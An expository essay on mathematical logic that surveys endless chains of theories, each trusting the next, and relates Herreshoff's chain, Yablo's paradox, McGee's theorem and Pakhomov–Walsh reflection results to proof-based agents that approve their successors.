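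A shorter argument works inside ZF and starts from the opposite assumption. A commenter on *Waterfall Truth Predicates* credits it to Jacob Hilton, and Fallenstein uses a version of it for a related chain. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let k be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. Then the condition C(k) fails, so the new axioms of T(k) have no effect and T(k) amounts to PA. The theory before it amounts to PA plus the soundness schema for PA. Repeating this step back to the start shows that T0 is rung k of an ordinary ladder above PA. ZF proves that every rung of that ladder is consistent, so it proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T0 is consistent. The rest of the argument runs as before.

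Hilton's argument also shows that T0 would be true only if ZF contained a contradiction. In that case, T0 would be an ordinary member of a sequence of true theories and the chain of trust would stop at agent k, so the chain is endless only if T0 is false.

### The theorem that ZF is inconsistent

The button problem gives a quick way to derive the false theorem. Let the agents in the endless line use T0, T1, T2 and so on.

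1. PA proves that if agent k presses the button, then T(k) does not trust T(k+1). (An agent that trusts the next theory can prove that somebody later presses, so it waits.)
2. PA also proves that if C(k) holds, then T(k) does trust T(k+1), because checking C(k) is a routine computation.
3. So if agent k presses, C(k) fails, which means that k codes a contradiction in ZF.
4. T0 trusts T1, so T0 proves that somebody presses.
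5. So T0 proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF.

All the later theories prove this as well. Assuming that ZF is consistent, it is a false Sigma-1 sentence, and proving it is a worse mistake than proving the false Sigma-2 sentence "somebody presses". The new theorem is about an ordinary computer program that goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on and halts when it finds a contradiction in ZF. T0 proves that this program halts, but it also proves, for each particular number, that the program does not halt at that number.

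An agent that uses T0 is therefore certain that some later agent k will examine the number k, find a contradiction in ZF, and have only plain PA to work with from then on. That agent won't be able to approve a successor by the usual argument. Agent 0 thus believes that the chain of approvals will end after a finite but unknown number of agents. For any specific number, such as 10 or 1,000,000, it can prove that the chain does not end at that agent. Every later agent believes the same about the agents after it, but in fact no agent is the last.

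Which agent is supposedly last also depends on how the designers coded proofs as numbers. With a different code, the agents would expect a different successor to find the contradiction, even though their task would be the same.

Using another theory in the condition only changes which false theorem T0 proves. Fallenstein remarks that the condition in the related chain could concern contradictions in T0 itself. The same change works in Herreshoff's chain, whose definition then no longer mentions ZF. T0 is still consistent, provided that all the finite rungs above PA are, but it now proves its own inconsistency.

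Designers also can't avoid the problem by picking a theory they don't mind the agent rejecting. If the theory in the condition really is inconsistent, some agent's check fails and the line ends. An endless line therefore requires a consistent theory, and the agents will be certain that it is inconsistent.

### Acting at a nonstandard time

A single agent with no successors can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose its theory is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this theory is consistent but false. Solovay (2004) points out in *PA is consistent* that readers who doubt PA's consistency can replace PA with Robinson's system Q, a much weaker theory of arithmetic.

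A machine examines the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, one per second, and rings a bell if it finds one that codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. The agent's instructions are to press a button when the bell rings. From its axioms, the agent proves that some number codes such a proof. Since the machine eventually reaches every number, the agent also proves that the bell will ring and that it will press the button.

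The machine examines 3,600 numbers in the first hour, and the agent can prove that none of them codes a contradiction, so it can prove that it will not press within that hour. The same is true of the first year and the first billion years. The agent can describe the moment when it will act only as "the second in which the machine finds the proof". It waits forever and never has a reason to change its mind.

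No contradiction arises, because the agent's theory has models in which the bell rings on a nonstandard day, later than every ordinary day. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* describes a computer's history in such a model. The computer is still running at every ordinary clock tick (0, 1, 2 and so on). It halts at some nonstandard tick and stays halted afterwards.

Induction does not rule this out. The machine is running at tick 0, and if it is running at an ordinary tick, it is still running at the next. But induction requires the second claim to hold at every tick in the model, and it fails at the nonstandard tick just before the machine halts. The agent's theory therefore cannot prove the premise it would need to conclude that the machine runs forever.

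An agent of this kind acts *at a nonstandard time*. Its theory proves that it acts, but in every model of the theory the action comes after every ordinary moment. Agents in Herreshoff's chain expect somebody to press their button at such a time.

A consistent theory that contains PA can prove that a machine halts when it actually runs forever, but it can't prove that a machine runs forever when it actually halts, because it has no false Pi-1 theorems.

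### Whether the false belief matters

This one-sidedness gives Herreshoff's chain a reasonable defence. If T0 proves that a checkable disaster never happens, it never happens. The agent's theorems about what a program does within a fixed period are also true, because PA can check them. The agent's one known mistake is to believe that an event will eventually happen, but later than any date anyone could name, so no observation will contradict that belief.

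Even if the line did end at some agent k, no real line of agents would get anywhere near it. Under an ordinary coding, a proof with a hundred symbols has a code number of roughly a hundred digits or more. One rewrite per second since the Big Bang would give a count of only 18 digits.

But if real lines of agents are this short, an endless chain is unnecessary. A ladder with 10^100 rungs above PA would also outlast any real line, and its theories are true. It would do no better with the button, since its agents would put off pressing it until they could no longer trust their successors. Herreshoff's chain has an advantage over such a ladder only if the line of agents is endless, and the defence assumes that no real line is.

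A false theorem can also affect what an agent does more easily than the defence implies. Suppose that an agent using T0 can either walk over and press the button or connect it to a program that presses it on finding a contradiction in ZF. T0 proves that both plans work, and an agent that acts on proofs has no separate way to tell which theorems are too odd to rely on. If connecting the program takes less effort, the agent does that and considers the job done, and the button is never pressed. This failure happens in the first step and involves no successors, so the length of the line doesn't matter.

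A deadline prevents this failure. If the goal is to press the button within a year, T0 proves that the program won't press it in time, so the agent presses it itself. Making success count for less the later it comes also helps, because the agent then values the connected button at less than any positive amount that someone can name. The false belief is harmless for goals like these and for preventing disasters. It does serious damage only for open-ended goals, which can be met at any time.

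The mistake is also hard for the agent to notice, since it never meets a contradiction. Even people who work on such questions can overlook it. In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant said they had been missing the distinction between consistency and soundness, which they didn't often think about.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use the chain to show that Löb's theorem does not forbid an endless sequence of theories, each trusting the next, with no loss of mathematical strength. They don't offer it as a set of beliefs for a real agent. Fallenstein defended the study of such chains against the charge that they could never be useful, but also did not want to use an unsound theory literally. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* likewise considers a similar system unlikely to be very useful, even if it is consistent.

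The best reason for rejecting the chain is that it undermines the case for building an agent that acts only on proofs. That case was that whatever the agent proves is true, so its designers can rely on its conclusions without checking each one. Designers who believe that ZF is consistent can't say this of an agent that uses T0, because they already know that one of its theorems is false. They can still trust the agent to avoid disasters, because the consistency of T0 is enough for that. But if they rely only on consistency, they don't need the soundness schema that made T0 false. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see more promise in a chain of true theories, which uses the same kind of condition to pass on less trust.

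## Yablo's paradox and endless descents of truth

Philosophers of logic studied endless chains of this kind before anyone built agents from them. The philosophers' chains involve truth instead of proof, but they fail in nearly the same way.

The best-known example is by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Yablo, in *Paradox without Self-Reference* (1993), describes an endless list of sentences S1, S2, S3 and so on, each of which states that every later sentence on the list is untrue. In the older liar paradox, a single sentence states that it is itself untrue, so it is true if it is untrue and untrue if it is true. No sentence on Yablo's list refers to itself or to an earlier one, but the list still leads to a contradiction:

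1. Suppose that one of the sentences, say S5, is true. Then S6, S7, S8 and all the rest are untrue.
2. So everything after S6 is untrue. That is exactly what S6 states, so S6 is true.
3. But S6 is untrue, by step 1. So S5 is not true after all, and the same argument works for every other sentence on the list.
4. So all the sentences are untrue. In particular, everything after S5 is untrue, which is what S5 states. So S5 is true, which contradicts step 3.

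### The pressing rule with truth in place of proof

In the button problem, agent n presses exactly when its theory does not prove that a later agent presses. If we replace provability with truth, agent n presses exactly when no later agent presses. The sentence S(n), "agent n presses", is then true exactly when S(k) is untrue for every k > n, so these sentences form Yablo's list.

If agents have perfect foresight, therefore, no pattern of pressing and waiting fits the rule. If agent 5 pressed, nobody after it would press. But agent 6 would foresee that nobody after it would press, so it would press, which is a contradiction. If nobody pressed, agent 5 would foresee that and press, which is also a contradiction. When the rule uses "proves" instead, some pattern always fits, because Gödel's coding supplies the sentences P(n).

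It follows that proof and truth have to come apart somewhere along the line. Suppose that, from some agent onwards, each agent could prove "somebody after me presses" exactly when it was true. Those agents would be following the version of the rule that nobody can follow. So for infinitely many agents, the sentence is either true and unprovable or provable and false. When all the agents share plain PA, it is true and unprovable, and every agent presses. In an endless chain of trust, it is provable and false, and every agent waits. If all the theories are sound, a false sentence is never provable, so infinitely many agents must press, each because it cannot prove something true about the agents after it. (As with the procrastination theorem, this assumes that arithmetic can describe the list of theories.)

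Leach-Krouse (2011), in *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness*, goes in the other direction, starting from Yablo's sentences and replacing truth with provability. In one version, each sentence states that the theory proves none of the later ones. In another, each states that the theory refutes all the later ones. The theory can neither prove nor refute any of these sentences, and they are related to its consistency in roughly the way Gödel's sentence G is. The first version resembles the rule for agents that share one theory, except that an agent following it would wait only if it could prove that a particular later agent presses. The agents in the button problem also wait if they can prove that some later agent presses but can't prove which one.

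### One axiom for each number

Yablo's argument is informal, and the result of formalizing it in arithmetic depends on how one writes the axioms. *Yablo's Paradox and ω-Inconsistency* (Ketland, 2005) adds a new predicate F to PA. In the button problem, F(n) would mean "agent n presses". One can state the rule as a single general axiom: for every n, F(n) holds if and only if F fails for every later number. One can also use infinitely many axioms, one each for 0, 1, 2 and so on, with each axiom stating the rule for that number only.

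The general axiom is inconsistent. The derivation uses only two facts about the ordering: every number has a later one, and the ordering is transitive. It doesn't depend on what F means.

The separate axioms are consistent but omega-inconsistent. They refute each of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. For example, if F(5) held, the axiom for 5 would imply that F fails from 6 onwards, and the axiom for 6 would then imply F(6), a contradiction. But since F(5) fails, the axiom for 5 also implies that F holds of some later number.

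The theory with separate axioms has a model in which the calendar is nonstandard and the only agent to press does so on a day after all the standard ones. Every agent on a standard day waits, and a later agent does press, so all the separate axioms hold. The general axiom fails on the day after the press, which none of the separate axioms covers, because that day's agent waits although no later agent presses.

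The informal argument fails between steps 3 and 4. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* explains, step 3 proves of each particular sentence that it is untrue, but step 4 needs the single statement that all of them are untrue. The *omega-rule* would license this inference, since it allows one to infer "every number has the property" from the infinitely many premises "0 has it", "1 has it", "2 has it" and so on. PA has no such rule because its proofs are finite.

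The result is the same when the sentences are about truth. PA can construct Yablo's sentences once its language has a predicate "true", and it proves in general what each one is equivalent to. Adding a separate axiom for each number n, "S(n) is true if and only if S(n)", gives a theory that is consistent but ω-inconsistent. Adding one general axiom that covers all n makes the theory inconsistent. Ketland therefore calls the list "ω-paradoxical" instead of paradoxical.

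T0, the first theory in an endless chain of trust, contains a copy of Yablo's theory. T0 proves that agent 5 waits and that somebody after agent 5 presses. It therefore refutes both "agent 5 presses" and "nobody after agent 5 presses", so it proves that the two are equivalent. It proves the same equivalence for each other agent, provided that a computer can produce the list of theories. If T0 also proved the general statement that the equivalence holds for all agents, it would be inconsistent, as the theories of the plain chain are. Herreshoff's conditions prevent T0 from proving that statement.

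The logicians' theory has one advantage over the trusting agents' reasoning, which is that it adds no arithmetical errors to PA. Ketland shows that the separate truth axioms prove no new theorems about numbers. In the button problem, "somebody presses" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, so the trusting agents get a fact about numbers wrong.

### Truth predicates without a bottom level

Alfred Tarski's standard response to the liar paradox separates languages into levels. The lowest level has no truth predicate. The next has a predicate "true" that applies only to sentences of the lowest level, the one after that has a predicate that applies to sentences of both levels below it, and so on. This rules out sentences that mean "this sentence is not true".

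Albert Visser asked in 1989 what happens if the levels have no bottom. His language has infinitely many truth predicates, true-0, true-1, true-2 and so on. Each predicate true-n applies only to sentences whose truth predicates all have numbers above n, and for every such sentence φ there is an axiom "φ is true-n if and only if φ". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) reports that adding these axioms to PA gives a theory with no standard model.

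In *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, Halbach and Rossi (2024) present Visser's result as Yablo's paradox with numbered truth predicates. S1 states that no later sentence is true-1, S2 states that no later sentence is true-2, and so on. Tarski's restriction allows all of these sentences, because S1 applies true-1 only to sentences that contain true-2, true-3 and later predicates. Over the ordinary natural numbers, each predicate must apply to exactly those later sentences that are in fact true, so Yablo's contradiction returns.

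A proof in Visser's theory can't reach the contradiction, because it uses only finitely many axioms and therefore only finitely many truth predicates. The one with the highest number can serve as the bottom of an ordinary hierarchy, so every finite part of the theory is consistent. Halbach and Rossi get an outright inconsistency by letting sentences quantify over the numbers on the truth predicates, which again replaces many separate axioms with general ones.

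Visser's result is close to the procrastination theorem, since both concern an endless list in which each item endorses the next. But Visser's axioms are much weaker than trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding a truth predicate to PA with only axioms of this form yields no new arithmetical theorems, so the resulting theory can't even prove that PA is consistent. Proving that all of PA's theorems are true requires stronger truth axioms, like those of PA+. An endless descent can therefore rule out the standard model even when no theory on the list proves anything about the soundness of another.

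Halbach (2002), in *Yablo's Paradox*, describes the same obstacle without using axioms. In terms of agents, suppose that each agent in a line has its own set of sentences that it counts as true. Agent n's set must contain exactly the sentences that hold of the ordinary numbers when "true" means "in agent n+1's set". If the line has a last agent, one can give that agent any set and work backwards to define the others. No such assignment exists for an endless line. The liar paradox is the case of a single agent whose set would have to meet this condition with respect to itself.

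Some hierarchies without a bottom do have standard models, however. The descending hierarchy mentioned in Kripke's 1975 paper on truth is a standard model, and Kripke corrected several writers who had assumed it must be nonstandard. It is built from a pseudo-well-ordering, an ordering that a computer can describe and that contains endless descents, none of which can be picked out by any definition in a very large class. As with the gap in the procrastination theorem, a designer could not specify such a descent.

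### McGee's theorem

Visser's descent uses infinitely many truth predicates, but one is enough to cause the same trouble. In 1985 Vann McGee proved that any theory containing a little arithmetic is omega-inconsistent if its predicate "true" obeys four rules that look quite harmless:

- If the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is true.
- If the negation of a sentence is true, the sentence is not true.
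- If "φ implies ψ" is true and φ is true, then ψ is true.
- If a property's instances for 0, 1, 2 and so on are all true, then "every number has the property" is true.

*omega-Circularity of Yablo's Paradox* and other later work also treat Yablo's list as a source of omega-inconsistency, but McGee's proof starts from a single sentence. *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (Stern 2017) gives a short version of the proof. Every sentence has an endless list of claims about it: the sentence is true, it is true that the sentence is true, and so on. A sentence is *true all the way up* if every claim on its list holds. Using Gödel's coding, one can construct a sentence M that is equivalent to "M is not true all the way up".

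1. Suppose that M is true all the way up. Then M is true. So it is also true that M is not true all the way up, since that is equivalent to M.
2. Every claim on M's list after the first states that the claim before it is true. So all the claims on the list are true, and by the fourth rule it is true that M is true all the way up.
3. Steps 1 and 2 make a sentence and its negation both true, which the second rule forbids. So M is not true all the way up.
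4. That is equivalent to M, so the theory has proved M. By the first rule it proves that M is true, then that it is true that M is true, and so on through every claim on the list.

The theory proves each claim on the list, and it also proves that one of them fails, so it is omega-inconsistent.

Stern also derives McGee's theorem from Löb's. If one allows the omega-rule, "true all the way up" satisfies the provability conditions from which Löb's theorem follows. The second rule then lets one prove that "0 = 1" is not true all the way up, and a contradiction follows by Löb's theorem. Leitgeb's *Theories of truth which have no standard models* (2001) had already made essentially the same connection.

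The main example of a theory that follows McGee's rules is Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's 1987 theory. It adds to PA a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including those that contain the word "true". A negation is true exactly when the original sentence is not, a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are, and a general claim is true exactly when all its instances are. Two rules let us go from a proved sentence to the claim that it is true, and from a proved claim that a sentence is true to the sentence itself.

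The Friedman–Sheard theory is consistent but, by McGee's theorem, omega-inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its arithmetical theorems are nevertheless all true. The argument starts with an arbitrary set of sentences counted as "true" and repeatedly corrects it. Each new set contains the sentences that hold of the ordinary numbers when "true" refers to the previous set. Each correction makes one more use of the two rules safe. A proof uses the rules only finitely often, so after finitely many corrections all its steps are valid over the ordinary numbers, and any arithmetical conclusion is true.

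So omega-inconsistency need not give an agent false beliefs about numbers, although it did in Herreshoff's chain. An agent using the Friedman–Sheard theory would be wrong only about truth itself, but it would still face the Löbian obstacle. Halbach and Rossi conclude from such theories that a consistency proof does not show that one has escaped a paradox. A consistent theory of truth can still exclude the standard model or make the notion of truth trivial.

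### Whether the list is circular

Yablo offered the list as proof that a paradox like the liar can arise without self-reference or any other circularity. According to *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of the Semantic Paradoxes*, Hans Herzberger had argued in 1970 that circles are not the only harmful pattern of reference. Graham Priest objected in 1997 that Yablo's list contains a hidden circle. Writing down the whole list requires a formula Y(x) that means "no number greater than x satisfies this formula", where "this formula" refers to Y itself.

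The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts Priest's point about the formula but doubts that it explains much. Roy Cook and Hannes Leitgeb showed that every formula of arithmetic refers to itself in this technical sense, and most formulas cause no paradox. Cook also built a version without any such formula, in which each sentence is an infinitely long conjunction, such as "S2 is false, and S3 is false, and so on." Priest's reply to such constructions is that nobody can write or reason through infinitely many clauses. A finite person can know that every clause is there only from a finite description that generates them all, and he argues that this description is circular.

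For agents, Priest is right about the description, since the sentences P(n) come from a formula that refers to its own code. But the failure isn't one of self-trust, since each agent in the chain trusts only later theories, not its own. Forster (2004), in *The Significance of Yablo's Paradox without Self-Reference*, locates the fault in the descent. If we assign S0 to level 0, S1 to level −1, S2 to level −2 and so on, each sentence is only about sentences on strictly lower levels, as Tarski required, but there is no lowest level.

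The descent causes trouble only in combination with the rule, which in both Yablo's list and the pressing case makes each item depend on everything after it. If each agent instead pressed exactly when only the *next* agent did not, even-numbered agents could press and odd-numbered ones could wait in an infinite line without contradiction.

Leach-Krouse gives an example in which such a descent has the same effect as a direct loop. PA proves Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability. The example replaces this sentence with an endless list in which each sentence states that PA proves all the later ones. If PA proves that the whole list holds, it proves each sentence on the list, so the whole list does hold. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves the whole list. So if each agent in an endless line approves a plan exactly when PA proves that every later agent approves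 it, they all approve it, whatever the plan is.

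## How much soundness an endless chain can pass on

Every theory in Herreshoff's chain proves the whole soundness schema for the next one, and every theory in it is false. A parent could instead prove only that its successor's theory is consistent, or only that the theory proves no false sentences of some simple form. Logicians have studied endless chains of these weaker kinds for decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to agents. They now know fairly exactly how much soundness a computable chain can pass on if its theories must also have that soundness themselves.

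### Gaifman's question

Consistent theories can't prove one another's consistency in a circle. Suppose T0 proves that T1 is consistent, T1 proves that T2 is consistent, and T2 proves that T0 is consistent. If T2 were inconsistent, T1 would prove that T2 is inconsistent as well as consistent, so T1 would be inconsistent too. T0 can prove this implication, and it also proves that T1 is consistent, so it proves that T2 is consistent. By the same argument applied to T2 and T0, T0 then proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if T0 is consistent.

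An endless chain never returns to its starting point, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Haim Gaifman asked whether there is a computable list of consistent theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found that there is. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) state a strong form of the result in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, where the theories can all contain PA and all be true. So at the lowest level of trust, an endless chain doesn't need false axioms. Fallenstein describes a list of this kind designed with agents in mind.

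The same three logicians also found a restriction. PA must not be able to prove, as a single general statement, that every theory on the list proves the next one consistent. Löb's theorem gives a short proof:

1. Suppose that PA does prove this general statement, and also that every theory on the list contains PA.
2. Reason in PA, and assume that PA proves "every theory on the list is inconsistent".
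3. Each theory on the list contains PA, so it proves that the next theory is inconsistent. It also proves that the next theory is consistent. So it is inconsistent itself.
4. So PA proves "if PA proves that every theory on the list is inconsistent, then every theory on the list is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they are all inconsistent, and since PA is sound, they are.

The most obvious list, in which T(n) is PA plus "T(n+1) is consistent", fails for this reason, since PA can prove all the links at once from the definition. The plain chain therefore fails even when each theory asserts only that the next is consistent, rather than sound. In a chain that works, such as Herreshoff's, PA can prove any particular link but not all of them at once.

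That condition has a precedent in a chain that Albert Visser published in 1988, about 25 years before Herreshoff's. In Łełyk and Walsh's version of Visser's chain, T(n) is a weak base theory plus the soundness schema for T(n+1), as long as no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF. Otherwise T(n) is the base theory alone. Herreshoff put the condition inside each axiom, but the two chains are nearly the same, and the theories in both prove false Sigma-1 sentences.

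### Levels of soundness

A theory is *Sigma-1-sound* if every Sigma-1 sentence it proves is true, and *Sigma-2-sound* if every Sigma-2 sentence it proves is true. Consistency is the level below these, since a consistent theory proves no false Pi-1 sentences.

The proofs below use an equivalent definition of Sigma-2 soundness. A *Pi-2* sentence has the form "for every x, some y stands in this relation to x", where the relation is checkable, so its negation is a Sigma-2 sentence. A theory is Sigma-2-sound exactly when it is consistent with every true Pi-2 sentence. If a theory contradicts a true Pi-2 sentence, it proves that sentence's negation, which is a false Sigma-2 sentence. Conversely, if a theory proves a false Sigma-2 sentence, it contradicts that sentence's negation, which is a true Pi-2 sentence. Similarly, a theory is Sigma-1-sound exactly when it is consistent with every true Pi-1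 sentence.

One can repeat Gaifman's question at each level. Is there a computable list of theories, all sound up to that level, in which each theory proves that the next is sound up to that level? If the theories themselves did not have to be sound, Visser's chain would answer the question at every level.

### A ladder of nonstandard height

At the Sigma-1 level the answer is yes. In *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) take an ordinary descending chain and give it a nonstandard number of steps.

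The bottom of the ladder is elementary arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. Each rung is elementary arithmetic plus the statement that the rung below is Sigma-1-sound. Let F be a certain fragment of PA with restricted induction. T(n) is then elementary arithmetic plus this axiom:

Some number p codes an F-proof of a false Sigma-1 sentence, and rung p − n of the ladder is Sigma-1-sound.

(If p is smaller than n, count p − n as 0.) The axiom is false, because F is sound and no such p exists. But elementary arithmetic can rule out candidates for p only one at a time. If the number 17 codes an F-proof of a Sigma-1 sentence, the sentence is true, and elementary arithmetic proves every true Sigma-1 sentence.

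T(17) can therefore prove that p is greater than 17, so rung p − 17 is not the bottom rung. That rung contains the statement that rung p − 18 is Sigma-1-sound. This statement gives the axiom of T(18) when combined with two facts about p: that p codes a certain proof, which is checkable, and that the sentence it proves is false, which is Pi-1. Adding true sentences of these forms to a Sigma-1-sound theory leaves it Sigma-1-sound. So T(17) proves that T(18) is Sigma-1-sound, and likewise every other T(n) proves that T(n + 1) is Sigma-1-sound.

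An agent that uses T(n) believes that it is p − n levels above the bottom of a finite hierarchy, and that its successor will be one level lower. Since p is nonstandard, counting down from it one step at a time never reaches the bottom.

It remains to check that the theories really are Sigma-1-sound even though their axioms are false. A version of Gödel's second theorem applies to Sigma-1 soundness. It implies that adding "F is not Sigma-1-sound" to F gives a theory that still proves no false Sigma-1 sentence. This theory proves the axiom of every T(n), so none of them proves a false Sigma-1 sentence either. (To build the same chain on top of PA, one can use ZF in place of F, provided that ZF is Sigma-1-sound.)

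The false theorem that these theories share is "F proves a false Sigma-1 sentence", which is Sigma-2, so this chain is sound to one level higher than Herreshoff's. An agent in Herreshoff's chain might leave the button to a program that runs forever, but an agent in Pakhomov and Walsh's never would, because every program it proves will halt does halt.

### Leaving out the first theory

The answer changes one level up, at Sigma-2-soundness. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no computer can produce an endless list of theories in which the first is Sigma-2-sound and each proves that the next is Sigma-2-sound. Their proof works by removing the first theory from the list.

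Let D be the sentence "there is a program that produces such a list". Reason in elementary arithmetic plus D:

1. Take such a program, with its list T0, T1, T2 and so on, and change it so that it leaves out T0. On the shorter list, too, each theory proves the next one Sigma-2-sound. This fact about the new program is a true Pi-2 sentence: for every link, there is a proof.
2. T0 is Sigma-2-sound, so one can add this Pi-2 sentence to T0 without causing a contradiction.
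3. T0 already proves that T1 is Sigma-2-sound. With the added sentence, it therefore proves D, using the shorter list as its example.
4. So T0 is consistent with D. Since T0 contains elementary arithmetic, elementary arithmetic is also consistent with D.

Elementary arithmetic plus D proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Elementary arithmetic therefore refutes D, and no such list exists.

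The barrier is at this level because of Step 2. "Every link has a proof" is a Pi-2 sentence, and Sigma-1 soundness only guarantees that T0 is compatible with true Pi-1 sentences, so T0 may disprove the claim that the links go on forever. The same step is the reason for the restriction on Gaifman's lists. If PA can prove the general statement about the links, then T0 proves it too, so its compatibility with T0 needs no separate argument and consistency is enough for the rest of the proof. Pakhomov and Walsh give a new proof of the older theorem in this way.

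### Where the button falls

With unlimited proof search and a computable list of theories, "agent n presses" is a Pi-1 sentence, so "somebody after agent n presses" is Sigma-2. In the argument that makes every agent wait, agent n uses the soundness of T(n+1) only once, for the sentence "somebody after agent n+1 presses". So if each theory proves only that the next one is Sigma-2-sound, every agent can still prove that somebody later will press, so nobody presses. Each theory has then proved a false Sigma-2 sentence, so none is Sigma-2-sound.

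For theories that contain PA, this is a second proof of Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem. It also shows that the procrastination theorem assumes more than it needs, at least for computable lists. Sigma-2 trust is what stops the agents from pressing, and Sigma-2 is the first level at which the theories in a computable chain can't all be sound if each proves that the next is sound at that level.

The level depends on the search being unlimited. If each agent instead stops searching after a number of steps fixed in advance, say a million for agent 0, two million for agent 1 and so on, and presses if it has found no proof by then, we can check whether a given agent presses by running it. "Somebody presses" is then only a Sigma-1 sentence.

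Let these agents use Pakhomov and Walsh's Sigma-1 chain. If agent n+1 waits, it has found a T(n+1)-proof of a Sigma-1 sentence. T(n) proves that T(n+1) is right about such sentences, so T(n) proves that some agent after agent n presses. The theories really are Sigma-1-sound, so some agent does press. Each theory in the chain proves that a later agent presses, so the agent that presses does so only because its search ended before it reached the proof. Nothing in the argument limits how long this takes. Each agent in this endless line trusts the next about the goal, and the goal is achieved, but their theories contain a false statement about F, one level higher than anything the task depends on.

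### Trust that no endless chain can carry

The theorem about Sigma-2 soundness rules out only lists that a computer can produce, but Pakhomov and Walsh rule out every list for a much stronger kind of soundness.

A *Pi-1-1* sentence has the form "every set of numbers has property P", where P can be expressed in arithmetic. An example is the statement that a certain ordering is well-founded, meaning that no set of numbers encodes an infinite descending sequence in it. The natural base theory is ACA0, which is about both numbers and sets of numbers and proves the same sentences about numbers alone as PA. Pakhomov and Walsh show that there is no infinite sequence of Pi-1-1-sound extensions of ACA0 in which each theory proves that the next is Pi-1-1-sound.

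The proof again leaves out the first theory. A single set of numbers can code an infinite list, so "some set codes a list in which every link has a proof" is the negation of a Pi-1-1 sentence. A Pi-1-1-sound theory is consistent with every true sentence of that form. The argument therefore doesn't need a program for the list, or even a definition of it.

The procrastination theorem doesn't cover lists that arithmetic cannot describe, and some of these lists are endless chains of true theories in which each theory proves the full soundness schema for the next, at least when soundness concerns only arithmetic. Such chains exist in the kind of ordering behind Kripke's descending hierarchy, which has endless descents but none that arithmetic can define. Each point in the ordering is assigned a theory consisting of PA and the soundness schemas for all the theories lower down. If some of these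 theories were false, there would be a lowest false one, since otherwise one could define an endless descent through the false theories. But all the theories below the lowest false one would be true, which would make its axioms true as well, a contradiction. So all the theories are true, and any endless descent through the ordering gives a chain of this kind, though a designer could not specify it.

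At the Pi-1-1 level even these chains are impossible, leaving only ladders. Each Pi-1-1-sound extension of ACA0 has an ordinal as its rank, and this kind of trust can pass only to a theory of lower rank. Pakhomov and Walsh show that for sufficiently strong theories, the rank equals the *proof-theoretic ordinal*, a standard measure of strength based on which orderings the theory can prove well-founded. Their 2021 paper, *Reflection Ranks via Infinitary Derivations*, gives a second proof using infinitely long derivations.

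The theorem may also explain why endless chains always look so contrived. Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, notes that the theories mathematicians use in practice seem to fall into a single order of strength with no endless descents. All the known exceptions rely on self-reference or similar tricks. Walsh adds that when mathematicians prove one natural theory consistent by working in another, they often prove its Pi-1-1 soundness too, and there are no endless descents in which each theory proves the Pi-1-1 soundness of the next. As far as anyone knows, a designer who used only natural theories would always get a chain that ends.

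### Lists that no computer can produce

Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov each asked whether the Sigma-2 barrier also holds for lists that a machine could compute with an oracle for the halting problem, a device that reports whether any given program halts. Walsh listed a version of this question as open in 2021. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how one describes the list.

If the list of theories is computable, each theory can prove which theory comes next by working through the program's computation. Otherwise, it may be unable to prove this, and "T(n) proves that the next theory is sound" can then mean several things. A formula can describe the list *by axioms*, stating which sentences are axioms of T(n), or *by programs*, stating which program prints the axioms of T(n). A description by programs allows two readings. On the *uniform* reading, T(n) proves that whatever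 program the formula picks out for place n+1, its theory is sound. On the *non-uniform* reading, T(n) proves that the program actually in place n+1 gives a sound theory.

The table gives the results for chains of Sigma-m-sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is Sigma-m-sound. Here m = 0 means consistency. Sigma-m and Pi-m sentences extend the simpler forms to m alternating quantifiers. The new chains can start from PA or any other true theory with enough induction.

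| Description of the list | Definitions that allow a chain | Definitions that rule one out |
|---|---|---|
| By axioms | Sigma-m for every m; Pi-(m−1) for m ≥ 2 | Sigma-(m−1) for m ≥ 2 |
| By programs, uniform | Pi-m for every m | Sigma-m for m ≥ 2 |
| By programs, non-uniform | Computable for m = 0 and m = 1 (the older results) | Sigma-m for m ≥ 2, if each theory proves that the list has a next entry |

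For Sigma-2 soundness and a list described by axioms, a Pi-1 definition works but no Sigma-1 definition does. A machine with a halting oracle can decide any Pi-1 question, so under this description the chain Montalbán and Shavrukov asked about exists. Under the uniform reading for programs, a Pi-2 definition works but no Sigma-2 definition does. Any list of programs that the oracle machine can compute has a Sigma-2 definition, and under that definition at least one theory fails to prove the required statement about the next. On the non-uniform reading, the impossibility result covers only lists for which each theory can prove that a next entry exists, and the paper leaves the other cases open.

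The new chains reuse Visser's device. In the simplest one, T(n) depends on whether any proof in a certain stronger theory, coded by a number up to n, ends in a false Sigma-m sentence. If none does, T(n) is the base theory plus "T(n+1) is Sigma-m-sound". Otherwise, T(n) is the base theory alone. For m = 2, no computer can check this condition in general, because it depends on which Sigma-2 sentences are true.

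This does not give agents a way to pass on Sigma-2 trust, although it appears to. The stronger theory never proves a false Sigma-2 sentence, so the condition always holds. T(n) is therefore the base theory plus one extra sentence, which a computer can write down for any n. This makes the list of theories computable, even though its official description is not. By Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem, some of the links must then fail when each theory is identified by its program. The same argument applies to the rest of the list from any later point, so infinitely many links fail.

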